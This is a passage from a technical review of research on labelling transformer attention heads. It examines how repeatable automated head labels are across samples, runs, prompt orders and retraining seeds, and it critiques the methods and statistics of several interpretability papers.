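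## Automatic labelling and how repeatable its labels are

A shared catalogue would have to cover thousands of heads in each of many models, so software would have to assign most of the labels. Tests that classify a head from its weights alone give the same scores every time. But most automatic methods also run the model on text, fit extra parameters or use another language model to write a description, and repeating any of these steps can change the labels.

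### Attention patterns as images

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) treats an attention pattern as a 256-by-256 greyscale image, with one pixel for each pair of tokens. Its vision model, AP-MAE, is a masked autoencoder, trained to fill in the hidden half of each image. After training on 72 million patterns, it can summarise a pattern as 512 numbers. The researchers first had to put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise the few tokens that receive most of the attention spoiled the reconstructions.

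The patterns come from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as they complete Java files. Katzy and colleagues trained a separate AP-MAE on each of three StarCoder2 models and tested it on the other two. Between the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the reconstruction error was 7% to 9% higher than that of an AP-MAE trained on the tested model itself. For pairs that included the 15-billion-parameter model, it was 22% to 40% higher. Katzy and colleagues call this increase minor, and it is small compared with how much the error varies from pattern to pattern. But a low error shows only that the attention patterns of related models look alike, not that their heads do the same jobs.

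The researchers then collected patterns from 11 tasks, such as completing a variable name or closing a bracket, and clustered them separately for each head, so cluster 2 of one head has no connection with cluster 2 of another. The clusters describe how one head's attention varies, but they don't provide types that several heads share. They are also hard to interpret. The paper likens a diagonal band over the last few tokens to an induction head, but a positional head would produce much the same pattern.

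The clusters contain some information about the model's performance. Katzy and colleagues recorded which cluster every head's pattern fell into for each completion, then trained a classifier to predict from this whether the completion was right. The classifier was correct 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on the ends of lines, and reached only 55% to 60% on variable names and text strings.

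Next, they zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier. For line endings in the largest model, removing a few of these heads produced a net gain of 271 right answers in 2,000 attempts, or 13.6%. The model had got exactly half of these attempts wrong before the removals, so the gain could be smaller on code that it mostly completes correctly. When they removed too many heads, the model got every answer wrong. In the smallest model, this happened after they removed 100 to 400 of its 720 heads. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline, so the ranking does find heads that the model needs. But accuracy improved at first whether they removed heads whose patterns pointed to a right answer or to a wrong one. A head's value to the classifier therefore doesn't show whether the head helps or harms the model.

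### Grouping vision heads by text descriptions

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, use labels that apply across heads. They studied the last four layers of the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used an existing method to list the phrases that best describe each head. One head in the last layer gets phrases about colour, such as "a charcoal gray color", and another gets phrases about places. They then clustered all the phrases by meaning, which gave 12 concepts, and selected five for their analysis: colour, shape, texture, object and location.

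They measure how specialised a head is by its "concept entropy". If $p_j$ is the share of the head's phrases that are closest to concept $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

A head with only colour phrases scores 0, and one with phrases spread evenly over five concepts scores about 2.3. Heads with low scores are "attribute heads", those with high scores are "generalization heads", and the rest are "mixed".

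The entropy is useful for recording that a head has several roles, but the method must assign each phrase to the nearest concept, even if none fits well. The score also doesn't fully support the name "generalization head", because a high score shows only that the phrases are varied. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that these heads hold abilities the model needs for new tasks, so they shield the heads from further training.

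### One gate per head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, sort heads by their effect on a task. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 and fit the gates while the model itself stays frozen. The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The first term is the model's error in predicting the right text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate's value, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed. The push is weak enough that it should determine a gate's value only when the head has little effect on the task.

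Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with no push. From that starting point, they fit them once with a push to open, which gives $G^{+}$, and once with a push to close, which gives $G^{-}$. Three invented heads show how the results become labels:

| Head | $G^{+}$ | $G^{-}$ | Facilitating: $G^{-}$ | Interfering: $1-G^{+}$ | Irrelevant: $G^{+}(1-G^{-})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays open under both | 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
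| Stays closed under both | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| Follows the push | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.93** |

The method needs only examples of the task, and fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models on syntax, common-sense and mathematics problems. When they switched heads off one after another, the results matched the labels. The model's predictions got worse without facilitating heads, improved without interfering ones, and stayed about the same without irrelevant ones.

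They also repeated each fit with ten random seeds. The seeds affect only the fitting of the gates, so the model is the same every time. The table shows the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5 for a role.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
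| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

Over all the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once.

Requiring the same label in all ten runs is strict, since a head that gets a label in 90% of runs would have only about a one-in-three chance of passing. But the syntax labels are much less stable than that head's. Across the four models, an average of 25.6% of heads were labelled facilitating. If each run had picked these heads at random, about 95% of heads would have been labelled facilitating at least once, and practically none every time. The actual figures were about 70% and 1%, so the labels are far from random, but almost every head that gets the label in one run loses it in another.

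Nam and colleagues think this happens because the model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each of which is enough for the task. If many heads do the same job, as may be the case for retrieval heads, the pressure to close gates will close those of the spare heads, and which heads are spare may depend on the random seed. Heads whose gates stay open will be labelled facilitating and the others irrelevant, even though they all do the same job. This would also explain why mathematics gave more consistent labels. It needs more heads at once (52.6% were facilitating on average), which leaves fewer interchangeable sets. A catalogue could allow for this by recording the share of runs in which a head received each label.

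The proportions were much more repeatable than the lists. The four models had nearly identical score distributions for a given task, despite differing in size and training.

The gates' results also partly match those of activation patching. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads that patching had identified as function-vector heads or as part of the symbolic mechanism had higher facilitation scores than other heads. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, so the comparison shows that these heads belong to at least one sufficient set, but not that a single run would find them.

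A "contrastive" version fits gates to preserve one form of a task while disabling another. After fitting the gates on five tasks, Nam and colleagues tested them on a sixth, turning singular words into plurals. Gates meant to disable instruction following lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% when the prompt gave an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it gave examples. Gates meant to disable learning from examples were less selective, lowering accuracy to 0% with examples and to 21% with instructions. How cleanly one can separate the heads for these two abilities therefore depends on the task and on which ability one tries to keep.

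### Agents that write their own labels

Gates show that a head matters but not what it does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model, could work this out by running experiments. For each component of a known circuit, Claude received 20 task prompts and could inspect attention patterns, project internal activations onto the vocabulary, and patch activations between prompts that it wrote itself. It proposed three to five hypotheses, chose new experiments, and repeated this until it settled on a description. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. It then grouped components with similar descriptions.

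The answer key was a set of published head classes from six circuits. One was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with 18 heads in six classes, which matches the original list without its eight backup heads. A second language model, GPT-5, paired each of the agent's descriptions with a published one. The agent came fairly close to the published results but rarely matched them fully. Overall, it did no better than a one-shot version, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and wrote its description immediately.

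These scores are hard to interpret because the answer key may be wrong. An earlier study labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head in the indirect-object task, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. The researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, far below the 90% that Voita and colleagues required of a positional head. The label may still fit the original task's sentences, but it doesn't describe the head well in general.

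The agent may also have memorised the answers beforehand. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the classes and their heads almost perfectly, though it added L1H4 and L2H2 to the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The agent never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and it mostly avoided the paper's terms, so its descriptions alone would not have revealed any memorisation. For another circuit, Claude could guess much of the published explanation from the task.

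To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the results were shuffled, so the agent was using the evidence. Performance hardly dropped when fewer were shuffled, either because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent filled the gaps from memory. Newer models would probably write better descriptions, but they may also have memorised more published circuits.

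Comparing conclusions also gives no credit for good research, such as the agent's frequent tests of its ideas on new kinds of sentence, which the one-shot version could not do.

The researchers therefore proposed a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the QK matrices of two heads, then separately the OV matrices, and averaged the two changes in the model's predictions to get a distance between the heads. The silhouette score of a grouping is the average over heads of

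$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.4, the head scores 0.25.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published classes | Agent (average) | One-shot (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
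| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking, Llama-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published classes score higher than random groups every time, which gives them some independent support. But their scores are low, and close to zero for coloured objects, so heads in different classes are often almost as interchangeable as heads in the same class. The test also has a weakness, because swapping two heads that barely affect the output will change little even if their functions differ.

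The agent's groupings also varied considerably between runs on the same model. In GPT-2 small, its silhouette score for the indirect-object circuit averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The researchers suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs.

### Relabelling an unchanged model

Simple rules based on attention are easier to repeat than an agent's judgement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied such rules to all 1,088 heads of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the models had to copy the target as the next word.

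The rules label a head by its average attention from the last position. A head can be a previous-token head if it places more than 20% of its attention on the preceding token, a sink head if it places more than 30% on the first token, or an induction head if it places more than 15% on the earlier copy of the current token. The rules then divide each average by its threshold, and the head gets the label with the largest ratio if that ratio is at least 1.5 times the next largest. Otherwise, the head is "diffuse" if its attention is widely spread. If it isn't, the head still gets the label with the largest ratio, provided its average exceeds the threshold for that label.

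Suppose a head places 24% of its attention on the previous token and 27% on the first token. These shares are 1.2 and 0.9 times their respective thresholds, so the previous-token ratio is only 1.33 times the first-token ratio. Whether the head is labelled diffuse or previous-token depends on how it spreads the remaining 49% of its attention, so a small change in the measurements could change its label.

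When the researchers drew new random words for the same task, 77% to 87% of heads kept their label. This is better than chance, since two unrelated labellings with the same label frequencies would agree on about 31% of heads in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. But roughly one head in five changed its label even though the model and the task stayed the same.

Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of labels. The labels also depended on how induction was defined. The rule above tests for attention to an earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern, whereas an induction head in the usual sense attends to the token after that copy. The two definitions gave the same label to 86.9% of heads, but mainly because most heads aren't induction heads under either. About 27 heads met the first definition and 100 met the usual one.

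Conclusions about groups of heads were more robust. In all 25 combinations of model and threshold setting, sink heads were underrepresented in the part of the copying circuit shared by all the kinds of text the study tested, and previous-token heads were overrepresented there. The overrepresentation was significant in 20 of the 25.

Similarly, the study found that repeated runs gave circuits that had different connections but behaved similarly. It identified circuits with an automated method that deletes connections between components as long as the output hardly changes. It ran this method three times on each of five sets of words, four of which differed in how common the words were. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same set. But across the five models, a circuit from one run did almost exactly as well on another run's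 prompts as on its own.

The circuits for common and rare words also differed, but only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches on equally common words. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.366 between circuits for different frequencies and 0.385 between circuits for the same frequency, so the difference is weak evidence that the model copies common and rare words in different ways. The researchers then took the connections shared by all five sets and added those found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 on the others, so the connections that had seemed specialised were useful for every kind of word.

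### Changing the order of a prompt

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the input more substantially. Their prompts state facts, such as "A is True, B is False", and ask for the truth value of an expression such as "not A or not B". In one version the facts come first, and in the other the expression does. The researchers selected the heads whose ablation did the most damage and gave each one of three roles:

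- **Splitting** heads attend to the commas between clauses.
- **Transmission** heads gather information within a clause, towards its last token.
- **Fact-retrieval** heads attend back to the words *True* and *False*.

The labelling method uses six attention statistics to score each head for every role, then assigns the role with the highest score. The fact-retrieval score, for example, depends mainly on how much the head attends to the facts, and each of the other five statistics counts for at most a fifth as much. The score rises a little if the head concentrates on a single token or has a stable pattern across two halves of the data. It falls a little if the head attends within the clause or to boundaries, or spreads its attention widely. The method sets no minimum score, so a head that barely favours one role gets the same label as a clear example.

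The number of heads with each role changed with the order of the prompt:

| Model | Facts first: splitting / transmission / fact-retrieval | Expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66 / 129 / 175 | 116 / 114 / 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 / 169 / 217 | 170 / 142 / 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 119 / 106 / 98 | 139 / 146 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 / 99 / 97 | 123 / 109 / 75 |

In both Qwen models, the number of splitting heads nearly doubled. We can't tell from the totals how many heads changed roles, because the set of selected heads also changed, growing from 370 to 397 in Qwen3-8B. The new totals would result if 23 transmission and fact-retrieval heads dropped out and 50 new splitting heads joined, with no head changing its label, but also if hundreds of heads had swapped roles. The questions differed as well, because the researchers used only those the model could answer reliably. For Qwen3-8B,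 these numbered about 15,100 with the facts first and 10,800 with the expression first.

The broader account held up better. In both orders and all four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. The three roles also appeared every time, but this was likely because the rule gives every selected head one of three labels. The ablation evidence for the roles was strongest in the Qwen models, where removing labelled heads did much more harm than removing others. In Llama, removing just eight heads lowered accuracy to about the same level whichever role they had, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between the roles.

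### Noise or a real change of role?

Some of the change in the Qwen models is probably real. These models can't attend to later tokens, so when the expression comes before the facts, a head can't attend from the expression to the facts and must do something else there, even though its weights are the same. Other heads also behave differently on different text, such as the head in Llama-2-7B that acts as a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on code. A catalogue should include such changes in the head's description, but average out changes caused by a small or unrepresentative sample.

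One can measure how often labels change between fresh samples of the same kind of prompt, and then how often they change between different kinds. Only the amount by which the second rate exceeds the first is evidence that roles depend on the input. For the logic prompts, this would mean labelling the same heads several times in each order and counting how many change label.

Even an excess may not mean that the model works differently, as the copying circuits showed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore also checked that its tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two skills relied on different components, and the same search found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their connections.

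Causal head gating needs a different check because its labels change between runs, even on the same model and task. If the cause is redundancy, more data won't make the labels consistent. Removing the facilitating heads found in one run and refitting the gates would show whether the model can still do the task with the remaining heads. If it can, the changing labels reflect real redundancy in the model, which a list of heads from only one run would hide.

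## Retraining the same model from new random seeds

Labels can change even when the model stays the same, but a shared catalogue also has to work for new models. The smallest change of model comes from training the same design again on the same data from a different seed. A head type that doesn't reappear after this retraining is unlikely to help with a model of a different design. Few researchers have checked whether head types reappear. *Position* (2026), a paper urging AI researchers to study how training shapes models, notes that most circuit studies examine a single model, so we usually don't know whether the circuit exists in a model trained from another seed.

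Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine new training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, that makes ten seeds per size, and each run has 154 saved checkpoints. The seed determines the starting weights and how the training text is shuffled, so a difference between two runs can come from either. Runs of the same size learn at a similar pace and mostly reach similar accuracy, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agree only moderately (a kappa of about 0.5). Two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended clearly worse than the rest. Researchers who study heads in these models without checking for such runs may mistake a training failure for ordinary variation.

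### Matching heads by where they attend

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations are for small models with two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, either with or without MLPs. They trained each design with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They trained each small configuration 50 times on 2 billion tokens. They trained the other two configurations, which use the design of GPT-2 small, five times each on 9 billion tokens.

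They score the stability of a head in five steps:

1. Pick one model as the anchor, and run it and a second model of the same configuration on 100 prompts.
2. Take a head in the anchor and a head in the same layer of the second model. Write out each head's attention pattern as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is 1 if the patterns are identical, and 0 if the heads never attend to the same token from the same position.
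3. Average this similarity over the prompts.
4. Repeat for every head in that layer of the second model, and keep the highest average.
5. Average these best matches over all the other models.

With $A_h^m(p)$ for the attention pattern of head $h$ in anchor $m$ on prompt $p$, and $N$ for the number of models, the stability of the head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h^m(p),\, A_{h'}^n(p)\big).$$

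If a head's best match scores 0.9 in one retrained model and 0.6 in another, its stability is the average, 0.75. The search for a match covers the whole layer because heads are numbered arbitrarily, so a head's counterpart may have a different number in the retrained model.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer (layer 1), fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the end. The dip was deeper in models with more layers, and in those with eight or twelve layers it usually occurred 40% to 80% of the way through the model. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, the scores rose only slightly. The best match for most heads was still in the same layer, though heads in the middle of the model more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

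Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Weight decay raised stability in the deeper models and in all the models without MLPs, and hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

### How much a match shows

The score has no baseline, and two heads with different functions can score highly. Suppose two heads each put 60% of their attention on the start marker. One puts the other 40% on the previous token, and the other head puts it on the current token. If $w$ is the share on the marker, their cosine similarity is roughly

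$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16} \approx 0.69,$$

which is about the same as the average in layer 5. With 80% on the marker, the similarity would be 0.94. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in Llama and similar models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. The effect is probably weaker in the models that Bali and colleagues trained, which are much smaller, but they did not measure it.

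One could leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. This would lose little of what a head writes, because attention to the first token adds almost nothing to the output, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains. The two invented heads would then score close to 0. But this version would not capture when a head switches off, which can also be part of its function.

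A match is easy to find in a layer whose heads all look alike, and shared sinks are one example of this broader problem. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a single model resemble each other most in the early and late layers, and least in the middle. The stability curve has the same shape. Several heads in the anchor can also match the same head in the other model. A score of 1.0 in layer 1 could therefore mean that every head returns in every seed, or that the layer contains many copies of one simple pattern. To separate these possibilities, one could compare a head's best match in another seed with its best match among the other heads of its own layer. Only a closer match in the other seed would show that a particular head has returned.

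The similarity measure may also cause part of the prompt-length effect. The first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads agree there. If they agree nowhere else and each attends to one token at a time, their similarity is 1 divided by the number of tokens, or 0.2 for a 5-token prompt and 0.02 for a 50-token prompt.

The benefit of weight decay is open to a similar doubt, because weight decay may make training runs converge on the same heads or may just flatten their attention. Smaller query weights tend to make attention more even, and two heads that spread their attention evenly have identical patterns even if their outputs differ. Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights were usually less stable, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.82 in the two GPT-2-small configurations, but anywhere from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer ones. They also list correlations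 of exactly −1 or 1 for two-layer models, but these are uninformative because two points always lie on a line.

The score also doesn't measure what heads write, so a name mover could score as a good match for a negative name mover, which has the opposite effect.

Bali and colleagues tested function in one experiment by zeroing the anchor's heads one at a time. Unstable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones. If this is right, the heads an auditor most needs to identify may be the hardest to find again. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, and each rests on only 8 to 16 heads. Some instability is also harmless. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a small transformer with two heads that can be removed with almost no effect. The weights of these heads differ greatly between seeds because training does not push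 them to agree.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which would explain how models with different heads can behave alike. But Bali and colleagues used a different measure for the stream, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both models. CKA ignores rotations of the stream, and a CKA of 0.9 isn't comparable with a cosine similarity of 0.7. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would give a fairer comparison.

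### Six seeds of a model that retrieves a code

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads from six random seeds, then looked for heads with a particular function in each trained model and ablated them. The training data was children's stories. Some contained one of 512 codewords, introduced by a phrase such as "The secret code is", and later a question asking for the code.

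To find the heads responsible, Xu collected each head's output at the question in 2,000 examples and calculated how many directions these outputs spanned. The formula is the one for effective rank, with squared singular values. A head that always attends to the same default position writes nearly the same thing every time and scores close to 1. A head that fetches the codeword writes something different for each code. In seed s42, four heads rose from about 2 to more than 20 just as the model learned the task. The heads that Xu picked in each seed were:

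| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| s42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| s271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| s149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| s256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| s123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| s314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

Of the 15 possible pairs of seeds, 12 have no selected heads in common, and L7H13 appears on three of the lists. Neither fact means much, because head numbers are arbitrary. The difference in layers is informative, since s42 relies on the first layer while the other seeds' selected heads are all in the last three layers.

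The evidence is strongest for s42. Its four heads put 14% to 27% of their attention on the codeword, compared with at most 6% for the other heads in the layer. At step 4,000 of training, removing all four cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while accuracy was 85% after removing four others from the same layer. Both removals made general text prediction worse by about the same small amount, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop in retrieval accuracy. When Xu removed only L0H15, the most important of the four, accuracy fell only to 60%.

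Xu then removed the heads selected in one seed from the model trained with another:

| Heads removed | Accuracy in s42 (step 10,000) | Accuracy in s271 (step 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 52.6% |
| The four selected in s42 | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| The four selected in s271 | 99.5% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| All 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 | 94.1% | – |

The s42 column shows that s42 hardly uses its last two layers for retrieval. In s271, removing the heads with the same numbers as those selected in s42 did as much damage as removing s271's own selected heads, although a caption in the paper states that other seeds' heads have no effect. Xu concludes that both models use the same four first-layer heads and that s271 also uses heads in later layers.

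That conclusion doesn't follow, because s42's head numbers pick out arbitrary heads in s271's first layer. The result suggests that removing almost any four heads there might do similar harm. Xu's random control for s271 covers only layers 6 and 7, so it can't rule this out. A control with random first-layer heads would show whether this is true. The selection was also less clear in s271, where the chosen heads changed by only 9 to 11 on Xu's measure, compared with 20 to 23 in s42.

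Even so, the models seem to have learned different solutions. A first-layer head can't use information from earlier heads, but here it can recognise a codeword from a fixed list by the token alone. This simple method should fail more often when the text contains distracting tokens. On a harder test with distractors and longer gaps, s42 reached only 33%, compared with 66% for s271. Two seeds are too few to link the lower score to the method, but an auditor would care about such a difference and couldn't detect it from the models' architecture and training data.

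### The same labels in seven models

Xu also labelled heads in six larger models, using six attention patterns: induction, previous token, duplicate token, first token, current token, and the tokens two to five places back. For each pattern, the selectivity of a head is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention on the target positions}}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $k$ the number of target positions. A head gets the label with the highest selectivity, provided that this is at least 30.

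Whether a head meets this threshold depends heavily on the length of the text. If a head puts 0.2 of its attention on a single target, its selectivity is $0.2 \times 255 = 51$ in a text of 256 tokens but $0.2 \times 19 = 3.8$ in one of 20 tokens. The first score is well above the threshold. In the shorter text, even a head with all its attention on the target would score only 19, so no head could get a label for a single-target pattern. Two auditors using the same model and threshold could therefore produce very different catalogues if their texts differed in length.

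Xu must also have used a different formula from the one above, which cannot give a score over 256 on a 256-token text. The paper lists a previous-token selectivity of about 98 million for L3H5 in Pythia 1B. Dividing by the head's measured attention to other positions could produce such scores, because that attention is almost zero for a very focused head. Scores would still depend on text length with this formula, and the same head would score 64 in the long text and 4.8 in the short one.

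In most of the ablations, Xu removed every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50. The models then had to complete a pair of random tokens that had occurred once before.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M (Xu's version) | 144 | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% | – |
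| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

(In GPT-2 124M, Xu removed the top six heads by the variety of their outputs, and three of them turned out to be previous-token heads.)

Every model has a small group of induction heads, and removing that group nearly eliminates its ability to do induction. In the three largest models, removing eight or nine previous-token heads had the same effect, as the two-head mechanism predicts. These removals are better evidence for a shared head type than attention patterns alone, because they also test how the heads work together.

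The effects are less impressive in absolute terms because the models could barely do the task. OLMo's 1% is 20 right answers out of 2,000. The controls are also unreliable. When Xu repeated one of them in Pythia 1B with eight new random draws and removed more heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. The original draw had raised it to 36%. Xu couldn't find out why. Removing OLMoE's four induction heads did 7.5 times as much damage on ordinary web text as removing random heads, which is somewhat reassuring.

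Xu's claim that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work is much weaker. Xu ranked the heads of three models by how varied their outputs became during training, took the top 30 of 144 or the top 80 of 384, and counted those that could be labelled. Both cut-offs select 20.8% of the heads, and most of those were labelled, so the result had to be a little under 21%. Another method counted heads whose induction selectivity was higher than 99% of scores for randomly chosen targets. It gave about 18% in Pythia 160M and 410M, but 26% in Pythia 1B, 27% in OLMoE and 5% in OLMo. Xu accepts that the share isn't universal.

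In the three largest models, 54% to 78% of heads get the first-token label, which hides other functions. L11H14 in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. A catalogue with one label per head would list it only as a sink, yet removing this head alone halves the model's induction accuracy. Xu therefore screened every head for induction separately instead of relying on its main label.

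Instances may also be stable within a single training run. Xu trained a GPT-2 model first on one collection of web text and then on another. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the second stage (a Jaccard overlap of 1). This is a mild test because the second stage was short and the texts were similar, but it suggests that an auditor could keep using a list of induction heads after a modest update to a model.

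Xu trained or tested only one seed of each of these six models, so we can't tell from the results how many induction heads a retrained Pythia 1B would have. Xu's companion study of indirect objects has the same limitation.

### Abilities that some seeds never learn

A seed can also produce a model that lacks a head type entirely. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition from different seeds fall into two clusters, one that handles longer sums and one that mostly fails at them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause in the attention heads, using all ten seeds of the five Pythia sizes covered by PolyPythias.

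Each task was a single prompt, and a model counted as having the ability if its most likely next token was right at the end of training. In one task, the model had to finish repeating a string of numbers. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some seeds of the smaller models never did. The successful runs learned the task at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each run the paper shows in detail, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for thousands of steps and then jumped between two checkpoints.

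To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues patched attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time. This changes which positions a head attends to but not its OV matrix. They then ranked the heads by how much the patch improved performance. For the number task, the top 16 included a previous-token head and a copying head. Patching several top heads together recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

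Many of the top-ranked heads were turning into attention sinks, so they had to exclude heads whose attention to the first token had increased at every position. The experiment is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but the patterns they present are only the interpretable part of a larger change.

The indirect-object task gave the least consistent results. In a run that did learn it, one head's attention from the last word moved from *John* to *Mary*, much as a name mover's would. But Baherwani and colleagues remark that even at the scale of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), most seeds often lack the ability. The closest Pythia sizes are 70 and 160 million. The best-known circuit in the field, found in GPT-2 small, may therefore be partly the result of a lucky seed. This may also help explain why Xu's 124-million-parameter model scored so badly on the task, though its training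 data also differed.

But a seed could fail this test and still have name movers. The test uses one sentence and requires the model to rank the name above every other token, a strict standard that GPT-2 small doesn't always meet. Baherwani and colleagues did not check whether the seeds that failed had heads that copy names.

The top heads also depended on the prompt in the repetition task. Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different prompts in Pythia 410M, using only the seven of ten seeds that solved every prompt. All ten had solved the original prompt. The Jaccard overlap between prompts averaged 0.23, well above the 0.05 expected by chance, but it ranged from 0.46 in the default model to 0.07 in seed 9. One could therefore list the heads that do the copying with some confidence in the default model, but in seed 9 a list made from one prompt would be nearly useless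 for another.

### In what sense a type recurs

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways heads in two models can correspond. They can do the same thing, sit at a similar depth, form at the same point in training, connect to other heads in the same way, or have similar weights. Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for calling two heads the same, but each of the others would make the match more convincing.

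Trott tested two of the five on previous-token heads in nine seeds of four Pythia sizes. These heads formed after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every seed. Across pairs of seeds of the same size, the growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' location was less consistent. In the 14M model, for example, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The timing result held when Trott used a different attention score, but the location result did not. Trott measured only attention, so the study doesn't show that the models depend on these heads.

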